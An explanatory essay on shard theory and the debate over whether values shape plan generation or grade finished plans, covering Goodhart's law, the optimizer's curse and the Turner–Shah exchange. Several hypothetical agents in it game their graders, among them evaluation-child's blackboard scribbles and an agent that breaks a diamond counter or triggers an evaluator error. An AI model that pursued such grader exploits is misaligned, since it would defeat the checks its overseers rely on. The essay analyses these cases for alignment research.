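# Values that shape which plans are generated versus values that grade finished plans

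## What does it mean for a value to shape plans instead of grading them?

Shard theory is an account of how learning produces values in people and AI systems. Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and colleagues, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), set it out in 2022, largely in essays on the web forum LessWrong. The "shards" are learned influences on decisions, active in some contexts and not in others. Shard theorists hold that values affect planning mainly by steering what a planner thinks of and which plans it drafts. On a more familiar view, the planner first thinks up courses of action and its values then score them.

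### Two pictures of planning

Ruth wants to spend Saturday with a friend who has a bad knee, and she cares that the friend has a comfortable day. A plan is a sequence of intended steps, complete or partly drafted, such as taking the ten o'clock train, walking along the harbour and having lunch at the fish place. Ruth's generator is whatever in her comes up with plans. She also has what researchers call a world model, a learned means of predicting what would follow from a plan, for instance that her friend would be limping by the top of the castle path's two hundred steps. A grader, or evaluator, is a part or process that scores candidate plans.

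Suppose Ruth plans by grading. The knee has no effect on her generator, which produces the castle, a museum, a boat trip and a ten-mile hike equally readily. She uses her world model to predict how each day would go, then scores each finished plan according to her concern for her friend. She chooses the plan with the highest score and rejects the castle because its score is low.

Now suppose her concern acts while she is still drafting. It turns her attention to benches, step-free stations and places to sit by the water, and she starts her plans from there, perhaps without ever thinking of the castle. When the harbour walk begins to look long, she thinks of the tram, before she has a complete itinerary to score.

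Either way the two friends end up at the harbour, so someone who saw only the outing could not tell how Ruth had planned it. The difference would show on other days. A grader can choose only among the plans that the generator supplies, so if the generator offers four strenuous outings, even the most considerate grader will pick the least strenuous of the four. Shaping can also miss good plans, because Ruth can't choose a plan that never comes to mind. She might never think of the castle, for example, even if it has a lift. One mind can plan in both ways, and the shard theorists' claim is about which way accounts for most of its planning.

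### Policy, reward and the time at which a grader acts

Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent has an internal state, and its policy picks an action based on that state. The choice can involve chance, so a policy maps the agent's state to the probabilities of its possible next actions. An action can be a thought as well as a movement. On a sunny Saturday, Ruth is more likely to think of the harbour next than of the castle, and in that sense her generator is a policy over thoughts.

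Reward is a number that measures how well things are going, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the reward signal, which measures immediate performance, from the value function, which measures long-run performance. "Value" in this technical sense is a forecast of future reward, while shard theorists use the word in its everyday sense, for what an agent cares about.

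A learned forecast of this kind can grade plans, but imperfectly. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the estimates do not necessarily converge to the true values. It also distinguishes between using a world model in the background, to improve the system's estimates and policy, and using it when making a decision, to look ahead.

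Grading can happen during training or when the trained agent plans, and much confusion about shard theory comes from conflating the two. Turner gives the example of a person who watches an agent bump around a room and rewards it whenever it touches a diamond. That person grades the agent during training, but this doesn't mean the trained agent contains a grader or wants good grades. It may have just learned to pursue diamonds. The shard theorists' claim about planning concerns how the trained agent thinks.

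### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrated the claim with a thought experiment about a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can decide what he cares about. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls this boy value-child. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and Turner calls him evaluation-child.

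The boys act alike while they are young. Evaluation-child uses his model of his mother to choose plans. He imagines her marking each plan for hard work and good behaviour and adding up the marks, then takes the highest-rated plan he can come up with. As he grows cleverer, he finds that other things affect the total. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym score slightly higher in his model of her, and he gradually comes to favour them. Much later, he discovers that a strange set of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head cocked at a particular angle, makes the model return ten million, where a good day used to earn eight or nine. He judges this the best plan he has ever found. Value-child is just as clever but has no reason to look for such a plan. If it did occur to him, he would reject it because he would predict that it involves no hard work.

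Evaluation-child fails without deceiving his real mother or tampering with her, because the grader is in his own head. Turner argues that he would also fail if a mathematical formula took her place.

Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a grader-optimizer. Some readers took the term to cover any planner that uses a grader, and on 26 December 2022 Turner clarified that the grader's output must be the main or only quantity the agent optimizes. A person would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan they would rate as the most fun, and they might then benefit from finding ways to distort their own ratings. Thinking of five things to do with a brother and picking the one that sounds the most fun does not make someone a grader-optimizer. A values-executor, by contrast, acts directly from its values and does not aim for a high score from a grader.

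Under this definition, an agent can plan by grading without being a grader-optimizer, and can be a grader-optimizer without planning by grading. When Ruth scores four finished outings and takes the best, she plans by grading, but she is not a grader-optimizer, because she is after her friend's comfort. With enough practice, Evaluation-child might stop scoring complete plans altogether. His wish for high marks would then govern which ideas came to him, and he would still be a grader-optimizer. The stage at which a value acts is therefore separate from what the agent is after, although the essays of 2022 often argue for both together.

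### Goodhart's law

Evaluation-child is an extreme case of the problem described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the law's usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang model Goodhart's law as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Maximizing M yields some mixture of higher G and higher ξ, depending on how often very large discrepancies occur. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the law holds only in a very weak form. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the options with the highest M, a higher M goes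 with a lower G.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) follows an earlier classification of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players who tend to be less able than their height suggested. In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held, and the problem may not show up under mild optimization. The blackboard scribbles are an example, since an ordinary school day would not reveal how the boy's model of his mother evaluates them. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure and the goal does not follow, because the measure never caused it. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims.

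### The optimizer's curse, with numbers

The overestimate produced by the regressional mechanism can be calculated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that several options are equally good and that someone estimates the worth of each. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1 (the usual measure of how widely errors spread). The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favorable error. On average, the chooser overrates the winner by 0.85 with three options and by 1.54 with ten, according to figures from Smith and Winkler reprinted in Ben-Haim's (2019) *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For longer lists, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula.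 With n options, the expected overestimate is about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last three rows below use this formula.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The overestimate keeps growing, but slowly. A hundred times as many options, from 10 to 1,000, roughly doubles it.

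The curse applies even when the options are unequal. The best-looking option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best option's estimate exceeds its own. Because the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's excess averages zero, so the best-looking option's excess averages zero or more. The curse is strongest when the options are equal. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate drops from 0.85 to 0.22, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. Errors that the options share also weaken the curse. If Ruth is wrong about Saturday's weather, she is wrong about every outdoor plan by much the same amount, so her ranking of those plans holds.

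The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a chooser can be too optimistic about an option that is still the right choice. Choices get worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose Ruth compares ten places she knows well, where her guesses are typically off by 0.5 points, with ten she has only read about, where they are typically off by 2. If all twenty are equally good, the best-looking familiar place will seem about 0.8 points better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 3.1 points better. She would usually choose an unfamiliar place even if all ten of those were a point worse.

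Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI systems that revise themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, tested them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions in the set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the version they would replace. A more accurate grader reduces the effect considerably.

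Scepticism also helps. Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This pulls down the suspiciously high estimates, and if the prior is right, the curse vanishes. Turner doubts that this would save a planner with a very large search space, because the prior will have flaws too and a wide enough search will find them. Ten choices at each of twenty steps already make 10²⁰ plans. The table describes a chooser who comes across favourable errors at random, whereas evaluation-child studies his grader to find them. For small searches, Turner grants that someone who weighs three research projects, and is grumpy while thinking about one of them, may choose badly without any disaster.

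### The two questions

Turner, Pope and colleagues drew two conclusions from this in 2022. They argued that an agent whose values steer its thinking is a different kind of agent from one that maximizes a grade, and that it avoids the worst of Goodhart's law because it is not searching for its own mistakes. They added that if the agent can reflect on its own thinking, it will steer away from plans likely to fool it. Readers on the forum contested both conclusions.

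One open question is whether the difference is real. According to Turner, some readers doubted that value-child could exist at all. Value-child discards plans that his world model predicts will involve no hard work, and it takes some argument to show that this is not a grade with two possible marks. A separate question is whether steering protects against Goodhart's law. The plan generator is also learned, so if Ruth has the wrong idea of what suits a bad knee, she will think of the wrong outings, and she may have no separate score that would reveal the mistake. Steering might turn out to be grading under another description and still be safer in practice because it examines so few plans, or it might be a different process with the same weakness.

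## How do shard theorists say values steer planning?

Shard theorists begin with how a value such as Ruth's concern for her friend's knee forms, because they think this explains how it later acts on planning. In his overview *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell says the program aims to explain how an agent's schedule of rewards relates to the values it learns, in people as well as AI systems. The podcast AXRP (2023) likewise introduced shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of forum essays by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, describes the mechanism itself.

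### How a shard forms

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains the theory with an example in which someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward signal in the brain. In a step called credit assignment, learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell the joke. Similar thoughts also become more likely in similar situations. After enough smiles, the person has what the summary calls a friendship shard.

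Pope and Turner give a longer example, about a baby and a pouch of juice. The taste of sugar triggers reward, and learning at first strengthens little more than a reflex to grab juice and drink it when it is in view. Later the baby has a rough world model, in which there is juice behind her. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and reflexively grabs it and drinks. Learning now also strengthens turning round when her world model places juice behind her. Over many repetitions the reflexes become tied to concepts in the world model, and the baby comes to act on juice that she can't see. Pope and Turner think that crude planning grows out of such rules, for example a rule to make whatever movement the world model predicts will bring a pouch into view.

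Like the agent in Turner's diamond example, the baby can learn to go for juice without wanting reward or having a concept of it. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a critical summary of the theory in December 2022, accepts that this can happen but doubts that it will hold for very capable AI systems. Training selects for systems that get more reward, and going for juice may do as well as going for reward across a narrow set of tasks. Chan expects fewer such substitute goals to match the reward across a very wide set, so training should favour systems that represent the reward and pursue it directly.

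Pope and Turner's account of how people form values also rests on the assumptions that the cortex starts out more or less random and that it learns both by predicting its own inputs and from reward. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that people build their values from experience. Genes could still matter by shaping what a person finds rewarding, but the reward system would then explain more than the juice story suggests. Even if Miller is right about where values come from, they might still steer planning in the way shard theorists describe, because that claim is about how the mind works once its values have formed.

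### The candy shard

Turner uses "value" for any such influence on decisions. To say that a student values doing well at school is to say that, in a range of situations, something in the student makes actions and plans more likely if they lead to learning, good grades or the respect of classmates. Turner's most detailed example is a shard for candy, made up of smaller rules that he calls subshards. He spells out three of them:

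- If the thing at the centre of the visual field looks like candy, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6, and the plan under way makes candy obtainable, set getting candy as a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The numbers are only illustrative, and Turner imagines a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewards over a lifetime. The rule about hunger and blood sugar matters most for planning because it responds to an unfinished plan, which Turner calls a plan stub. Suppose a hungry man has decided to walk to the post office and has thought only about the route, which passes a sweet shop. This is enough to trigger the rule, and he adds a stop at the shop without drawing up and comparing itineraries with and without it. But the rule does have to detect that candy is within reach, so it contains a small judgment about the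 unfinished plan.

That rule passes its subgoal to what Turner calls a planning API, after the interfaces that programs use to call on each other. In this version, the shard sets the subgoal and some general planning ability works out how to reach it.

A shard can also act more gently, by changing how likely each next thought is. Turner describes this in terms of logits, the raw numbers a language model assigns to each possible next word. The model turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the castle, the museum and the harbour are equally likely to be Ruth's next thought. If her concern for her friend adds 1 to the harbour's logit and takes 1 from the castle's, the harbour's probability rises to 67%, while the museum's falls to 24% and the castle's to 9%.

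Small influences on each choice add up over a long plan. Suppose Ruth makes five choices in drafting her Saturday, each between an option with stairs and one without. With no concern for her knee, she would be equally likely to think of either option, and would draft a day without stairs about 3% of the time. If her concern makes the step-free option twice as likely as the other at every choice, the figure rises to about 13%, even though nothing scores the whole day.

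### Bidding, and what the theory leaves open

The baby often has more than one active shard. She might turn towards the juice, then back towards a friendly adult, then towards the juice again, and get neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to discourage this dithering, so that the baby's planner comes to settle on one course of action. They describe this process as a kind of bidding. An active juice shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that won't.

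When Pope and Turner say that the juice shard "bids" for a plan, they mean that it affects the baby's thinking in whatever ways have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. They don't mean that it argues for juice like a tiny agent. In Chan's example, if recalling the taste of juice has tended to lead the baby to plans that got her some, the shard will come to trigger that memory at useful moments. There is no reason to expect the shard to use a trick that has never occurred in her thinking.

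Shard theory differs from theories that divide the mind into subagents, each a more or less rational planner with its own goal. By default, a shard does no planning or searching. Turner guesses that even the most sophisticated shards have no private world model, but he is unsure how such shards behave. Shard theorists do expect some shards to act strategically. For example, a health shard might lead someone to walk home by a route that avoids the candy shop. The candy shard then never becomes active, so it gets no further reward and should lose influence over time.

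Chan writes that the theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. He adds that it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Another reader complained that the essays describe simple reflexes and shards that negotiate like rational agents, but skip what happens in between. Turner thought the gap was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

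These omissions matter for whether steering differs from grading. The example of Ruth's next thought assumed that each shard adds a number to a logit, so several shards can be combined by adding their numbers. If a love of medieval history adds 1 back to the castle's logit, the harbour's probability drops to 58%, and the castle and the museum get 21% each. But a planner could also write out three complete itineraries, measure how strongly the active shards support each one, and carry out the one with the most support. That would be grading in the ordinary sense, and "bidding" would describe it as well as it describes adding numbers to logits.

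### Planning with no planner

In a 2022 forum exchange, Foster defended a version of shard theory in which neither brains nor advanced neural networks have a separate planning component. On his view, planning happens when the same circuits run repeatedly on their own output. He compared this to a language model, which takes in a text, assigns probabilities to the next word, adds a word, and then takes in the longer text. The model can write out a plan this way without a planning module. In a mind, Foster argues, the current thought activates the shards that respond to it, these shards make some next thoughts more likely than others, and the next thought becomes the new input.

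Foster gives the example of a person with a diamond shard who wonders about robbing a jewelry store. The idea of jewelry activates related ideas, such as "expensive" and "diamond", and these activate the diamond shard, although more weakly than the sight of a real diamond would. The shard then makes the person more likely to continue that line of thought. With a shard against spiders, the idea of a spider is enough to make a line of thought less likely to continue, whatever the format of the plan and whether the spider is present, remembered or imagined. Foster acknowledges that the shard has no effect if the person never thinks about whether the plan involves spiders.

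Foster also thinks that learning happens during planning. He suggests that the brain uses something like temporal-difference learning, which revises a forecast of future reward as soon as a later forecast disagrees with it, without waiting for the reward itself. The feeling that an idea is better than expected would then strengthen the thoughts that led to it. This makes learning fast enough to matter within a single planning session, but it also means that a mind that works this way constantly forecasts how promising its thoughts are. Those forecasts are a kind of evaluation, even though they apply to thoughts in progress and help change the generator.

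Foster's opponent in the exchange held that a mature mind has a fairly simple, general-purpose search procedure that is much the same for every goal and draws on a far more complicated world model. Foster replied that effective search depends on a huge stock of stored facts and skills, and that no compact search algorithm exists apart from them. Neither offered an experiment, and the comparison with language models can't settle the question, because a network that produces one word at a time might still compare several options internally before each one.

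What it means for values to steer planning depends on whether the planner is separate from them. If it is, a value can set a goal and the planner can search for the best way to reach it, perhaps by scoring many complete plans. With Foster's circuits, the values are part of the generator, so there would be no separate planner to receive a goal. Shard theorists as a group are not committed to Foster's view, since Chan's summary describes shards that bid to influence a planner, and Turner's candy shard has a planning interface.

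### Attention, drafting and revision

"Values steer planning" can mean at least three things, and some are much easier to accept than others.

On the most modest reading, values steer planning by directing attention. A hungry person, for example, notices bakeries. Almost anyone could agree with this, including people who think every decision ends with grading the options, since attention helps determine which options there are to grade.

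On a stronger reading, values also influence which plans a person drafts. Ruth and someone else might notice the same bench, but Ruth is more likely to make it the next stop in her plan. If this influence is strong enough, grading the finished plans adds very little. When nineteen out of twenty of Ruth's drafts would suit her friend, picking one at random works nearly as well as picking the best. Ruth may still grade her plans at the end on this reading, but the grade explains little of what she does.

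On the strongest reading, values also revise a plan while it is being drafted. Ruth sees that the harbour walk she is planning is getting long, so she adds a tram ride. That requires something in her to register that the draft is going badly, which is more than noticing or favouring benches. Turner's account includes this kind of revision. In reply to a reader, he wrote that on his model "shards grade and modify plans", including plans about what to think about next. His pseudocode for such a planner also compares each draft with a changed version.

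Shard theorists therefore don't deny that minds evaluate plans, but Turner does deny that the agent searches for whatever plan would get the highest evaluation. Ruth changes the long walk because she dislikes it, not because she is looking for a day that would make her feel the strongest possible approval. An agent could evaluate each of its drafts many times and still be a values-executor rather than a grader-optimizer.

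In Turner's account, active shards also influence what a person thinks about next, because choosing to think about something is a decision like any other. Someone considering whether to spend five more minutes on a piece of writing may want to learn, to rest and to impress a reader, and the combined effect of these desires determines whether the thinking goes on. Turner also describes a man who is kind everywhere except at one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. While he is somewhere else, his kinder values can lead him to avoid the house and try to change, but only if he can predict how he would behave there.

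### Why Turner calls "maximize my value" a type error

Turner argues that talk of maximizing a value is a type error, the programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. A shard takes in a mental context and influences what the person does or thinks next. It doesn't have to rank plans or score them, and without a score, he says, there is nothing to maximize.

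One could measure, for example, how strongly the neurons of the candy shard fire. They would probably fire most strongly in response to some bizarre input that happens to excite them, rather than a situation with a lot of candy, just as the blackboard scribbles excited evaluation-child's model of his mother. The person still cares about candy in the usual way, and the bizarre input is no reason to think the caring is fake.

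Turner admits that the complaint is a little pedantic, since people who speak of maximizing their values often mean only that they want to do as much good as they can by their own standards. The argument also depends on his definition of a value as an influence on decisions, which need not come with a scale. It will not persuade someone who uses "value" to mean what a person would choose on reflection, or a goal the person can state. One critic replied along these lines that a person can notice a shard, work out what it is for, adopt that as an explicit goal and then maximize it.

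However the dispute over words is settled, a person may have no single part that could pick the plan with the most candy out of a trillion. If so, an AI developer could not copy the person's values by finding that part and attaching a powerful search to it. Whether shards lack a scale for rating plans in practice is a separate question. A shard that compares drafts, as in Turner's pseudocode, must have at least a rough one.

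### Values that survive the loss of some parts

Turner argues that a value is made of so many small rules that it can lose some of them and remain much the same. A person who lost the rule about salivating would still value candy. The value would also survive many changes to its rules, such as a rule responding to the word "sweets" instead of "candy", or the hunger needed to trigger it dropping from 20 to 14. Turner calls such influences "nonrobust". No single one has to be exactly right, and he doesn't think it makes sense to ask whether a shard is perfect.

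Some changes to a value's rules would matter. If every rule about candy came to be about flowers, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The value's central concept has to survive, at least roughly, and its rules must activate often and strongly enough to affect the person's life. Turner gives two students as an example of harmless variation. One cares slightly more about grades and spends extra time on test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a quiz because of a physics book. Both care about school, though, and both will probably learn a lot and do well.

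Flaws in evaluation-child's grader are more dangerous than flaws in the students' values, because a single greatly overrated plan would win his search. The students don't search for such plans, so they mostly don't exploit the flaws in their own values.

One reader replied that the difference has less to do with whether a value is a grader than with how simple it is. A grader could compare a plan with a billion stored patterns, each with its own mark, and take a weighted average of the marks. Deleting a few patterns would hardly change the result. A value made of many small parts can therefore tolerate damage whether it grades plans or steers planning, so this tolerance alone is not evidence for steering.

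Tolerating a change in everyday behaviour is also weaker than tolerating it everywhere. Another reader was not convinced that an agent's choices change smoothly as its shards change. A slightly stronger candy shard might make no difference to a thousand ordinary decisions and then lead the agent to choose a terrible plan for getting candy. The same reader worried about values that are vague where precision matters, such as an AI's concern for humans that leaves open whether keeping them comatose would count. Foster noted a drawback for shard theorists: if influences depend on context, a good influence that developers instil in one setting may fail to appear in another. A student who works hard at school may not do so on holiday, even if no rules have been added or deleted.

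## Does the shard theorists' own sketch of a planner still contain a grader?

In an appendix to *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner sketched in pseudocode how an agent like value-child might plan. The agent cares about diamonds, and a function called diamondShard represents that value. Turner called the sketch preliminary and thought it left a lot out, but it is more exact than the rest of his account of steering, and it does contain a grader. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued with him at length about what the grader's presence implies.

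### How the planner works

The planner starts with a plan to do nothing and improves it bit by bit:

1. The world model predicts what would follow from the current plan, and diamondShard scores the prediction by how many diamonds it contains.
2. The generator, a function that Turner named planModificationSample, proposes five changes to the current plan.
3. The planner takes the first change, asks the world model what would follow from the changed plan, and scores the result with diamondShard. If the score is no higher than the current plan's, the planner tries the next change.
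4. As soon as a changed plan scores higher, it becomes the current plan, and the generator proposes five new changes to it.
5. If all five changes fail, the agent carries out the current plan.

Turner evidently meant this, but the printed code differs in two places. At step 3 it passes the old plan to the world model instead of the changed one. If the code were run as printed, the agent would compare the plan to do nothing with itself, never find an improvement, and do nothing. After an improvement, the printed loop also moves on to the rest of the same five changes, although Turner mentions generating more in his note on that line.

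Suppose the agent is in a room with a chest of drawers. Doing nothing would yield no diamonds. The first change, walking to the window, would also yield none, so the planner drops it. The second, opening the top drawer, would yield two, so the planner adopts it without checking the other three, even if one of them, calling a jeweller, would have yielded forty. The next five changes all start from the plan to open the drawer. The result can also be a plan to do more planning. Turner mentions that the agent might use some other method to search for better ways of making diamonds.

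In this code, the value acts only by scoring each draft, which determines whether the planner accepts or rejects a change. The generator receives the current plan and the number five but nothing from diamondShard, so the value affects the next draft only by determining which plan the generator starts from. Turner's prose describes values that direct attention and make some thoughts more likely than others, but the sketch includes neither effect.

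Taking the first improvement, instead of the best of the five, does not remove the optimizer's curse either. The planner replaces its plan only when a new one scores higher, so its current plan always has the highest score so far. If every plan were equally good and the scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a planner that had examined 100 plans would overrate its current one by about 2.5 on average, the same as if it had graded all 100 together and picked the highest-scoring. Stopping early helps. If the twentieth plan it examines is an improvement, there is an 80% chance that none of the next five beats it and the search ends. But a planner that drafted twenty complete plans and then graded them would be protected in the same way.

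### Shah's objection

The sketch surprised Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary consequentialist planner, which predicts where its plans would lead and prefers those that lead to more of what it wants. He had expected Turner to count such a planner as a grader-optimizer, with the generator and the loop as the optimizer and diamondShard, applied to the predicted consequences, as the grader. If that is right, Turner's own example of a promising design is a grader-optimizer, and grader-optimizers can't be as hopeless as Turner had argued. If it is wrong, Shah wanted to know why, and what change to the code would make the planner a grader-optimizer.

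Turner's definition, which requires a high grade to be the agent's main aim, was supposed to settle whether the sketch contains a grader. Shah had read the definition and didn't see how it excluded the sketch. As far as he could tell, the only point of proposing changes to the plan was to find some that diamondShard would score highly.

Turner replied with a comparison to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network in small steps, each of which reduces the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Turner thinks that gradient descent behaves very differently from a procedure that picks at random among the networks with the lowest possible loss, even though one could say that the only point of each step is to lower the loss. He passed on an example from Pope, who pointed to experiments with DeepMind's Gopher language models. The researchers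 trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters in two ways, directly and by having it imitate a network with 7.1 billion. Turner argued that if gradient descent simply found the lowest loss a network could reach, imitating the larger network would not reduce the loss any further.

Shah thought that treating gradient descent as a search for the lowest loss was still a decent first approximation. The comparison with gradient descent does support Turner's point that improving a plan step by step is not the same as finding the highest-scoring plan. But gradient descent needs a loss function to take any steps, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the planner lacks a grader. It suggests only that the planner may not optimize very hard for its grader's score.

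The two also tried to find a better definition. Shah wanted one that would:

- cover the systems that developers might get from training methods built on human judgment, such as approval-directed agents, which do whatever an overseer would approve of, or debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge;
- leave out Turner's sketch;
- explain why the systems it covers would probably end in disaster, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to values-executors.

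Shah asked for all of this because Turner was using the distinction to argue for shard theory over those methods. He tentatively suggested two definitions. The first was that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose planner models its grader. But Turner expected a mature values-executor to know its own weaknesses and guard against them, which it could hardly do without a model of its grader. The second was that the grader has to be complicit, meaning that it would approve of a search for ways to trick it. Turner rejected this too, by contrasting two imaginary shards.

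### A shard for diamonds and a shard for the score

Asked what would turn the sketch into a grader-optimizer, Turner at first said that one need only replace diamondShard with what he called diamondShardShard. An agent with a diamond shard cares about diamonds. An agent with a diamond shard-shard cares about the output of the part that evaluates diamonds. Shah wrote each of them as a function one line long. Both look at the world model's prediction, but one looks up the number of diamonds and the other looks up the output of a component called diamondGrader. The difference matters when a plan interferes with the grader, as with these invented figures:

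| Plan | Diamonds predicted | Grader output predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the method for making diamonds | 100 | 100 |
| Make the grader's counter malfunction | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The agent with the diamond shard improves its method, while the agent with the shard-shard breaks the counter. Turner objects to the word "complicit" because the shard-shard gets exactly what it cares about by tricking a different part of the agent, not itself.

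Shah accepted that the two agents could behave differently but still found the designs nearly equivalent, because each agent chooses plans by the output of a predictive model. The diamond shard uses the world model alone, and the shard-shard uses the world model combined with the grader. The shard-shard might still work out fine for getting diamonds if the grader could examine the whole plan and gave low marks to any plan that would end with it being fooled or replaced. Both designs need something that detects when a plan will deceive an evaluator, and the planner, which Turner had left unchanged, puts the same pressure on each. So the case against the shard-shard depends on predicting that the grader would be very bad at detecting tricks.

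This depends on when the grader rates plans. In notes on a conversation with Turner, Shah considered a planner that rates plans by its evaluator's future output. He agreed that this makes the agent worse, since it might well carry out a plan to trigger an arithmetic error that sends that output to infinity. He attributed this to a badly designed grader. The grader he had in mind rates a plan by its current standards before the agent carries it out, and gives low ratings to plans to look for errors in the grader.

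With that grader, the agent in the table would improve its method too. But someone has to build in the disapproval, whereas the diamond shard rejects the broken counter because the plan yields no diamonds. This counts in Turner's favour, provided the world model is accurate. The diamond shard would also accept a plan that fooled the world model into predicting diamonds, and Turner concedes that an adversarial input could do this. He expects only that the shard won't bid for plans to fool itself.

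### The activist and the businessman

Shah's argument relied on the planner staying the same when one shard replaces the other. Turner then took back his earlier answer, which Shah had adopted, and apologized for criticizing Shah for it. He now said the generator would change as well, because it has been shaped by whatever the agent came to care about.

Turner's example is an animal-welfare activist and a businessman. They grade plans differently, the activist by how happy the animals will be and the businessman by how well his firm will do. They also come up with different plans, because years of attending to different things and learning from different experiences have refined what each can predict and what occurs to them. If the businessman adopted the activist's standards for a day, he still wouldn't have the activist's ideas. His larger point was that an agent's plan generator and grader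 develop together in practice, so an engineer couldn't swap either one for another model, even though the two can be separated in theory.

An agent that learned to care about the grader's output would have picked up many tricks for raising it, and its generator would readily propose studying how the grader works. An agent that learned to care about diamonds would not have practiced this. It might still stumble on a plan that happened to fool its evaluation, but Turner would be surprised to see it propose an attack on its own grader. Suppose the diamond agent's generator proposes an attack once in a million changes, the other agent's generator does so once in a hundred, and each planner examines fifty changes. The chance that at least one attack is proposed is then 0.005% for the diamond agent and about 39% for the other.

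This is a better defence than the definition. It puts most of the protection in the generator, as one would expect from shard theory's main claim about planning. Shah's notes even contain a version of the same point. He agreed that replacing the generator with a brute search for whatever input would maximize the evaluator's output would make a harmful plan more likely. But he thought the danger would come from the change in which plans the agent considers, and that calling the new agent a grader-optimizer would add nothing.

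Shah said he didn't really disagree with any of the activist example but didn't see why it mattered. If the generators differ because the agents received different rewards, anyone who claims that one agent is safer has to discuss those rewards and how they came about. Turner's comparison of grader-optimizers with values-executors left out that history and considered only how each agent is motivated once it exists. Shah had asked from the start why training should produce value-child rather than a child with slightly different values.

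Shah is right about the text of the sketch. An engineer could put in a generator that had learned to fool graders during training without changing the rest of the program, so the sketch alone can't show that the agent is safe. But Turner could reply that the contents of the generator are a fact about the agent as it runs, whatever produced them. Someone with good enough tools might examine a generator and find that it rarely proposes attacks on the grader, without knowing its training history. Without such tools, that history is the main reason to expect one kind of generator rather than the other, and Turner's reply appeals to it.

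### Graders with many parts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, imagined a grader made of a billion patterns to show that a grader can survive losing a few parts as well as a shard can.

His point applies to the sketch, where diamondShard is a single function with its contents left blank. A programmer could fill it with a few thousand small rules like those of the candy shard, each adding a little to the score when a plan would lead to diamonds. The function would then fit both Turner's description of a shard and Byrnes's description of a grader. Under either description, it would survive the loss of some rules because no single rule contributes much of the score.

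Byrnes concluded that Turner was really objecting to a particular kind of grader, one that is simple, is never updated, ignores whether a plan seems sketchy, and is applied to an enormous range of possible plans. After the two talked further, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the December 2022 clarification of what counts as a grader-optimizer.

A later commenter on the essays thought that Turner had confused two facts about people. The first is that everyone does what feels like a good idea, and this feeling works as a grader of thoughts. It is hard to imagine a mind that doesn't work this way. The second is that only some people, such as committed hedonists, plan to get the feeling itself. On this account, Turner is right to worry about the hedonist, but his diamond agent has a grader in the ordinary sense, like everyone else.

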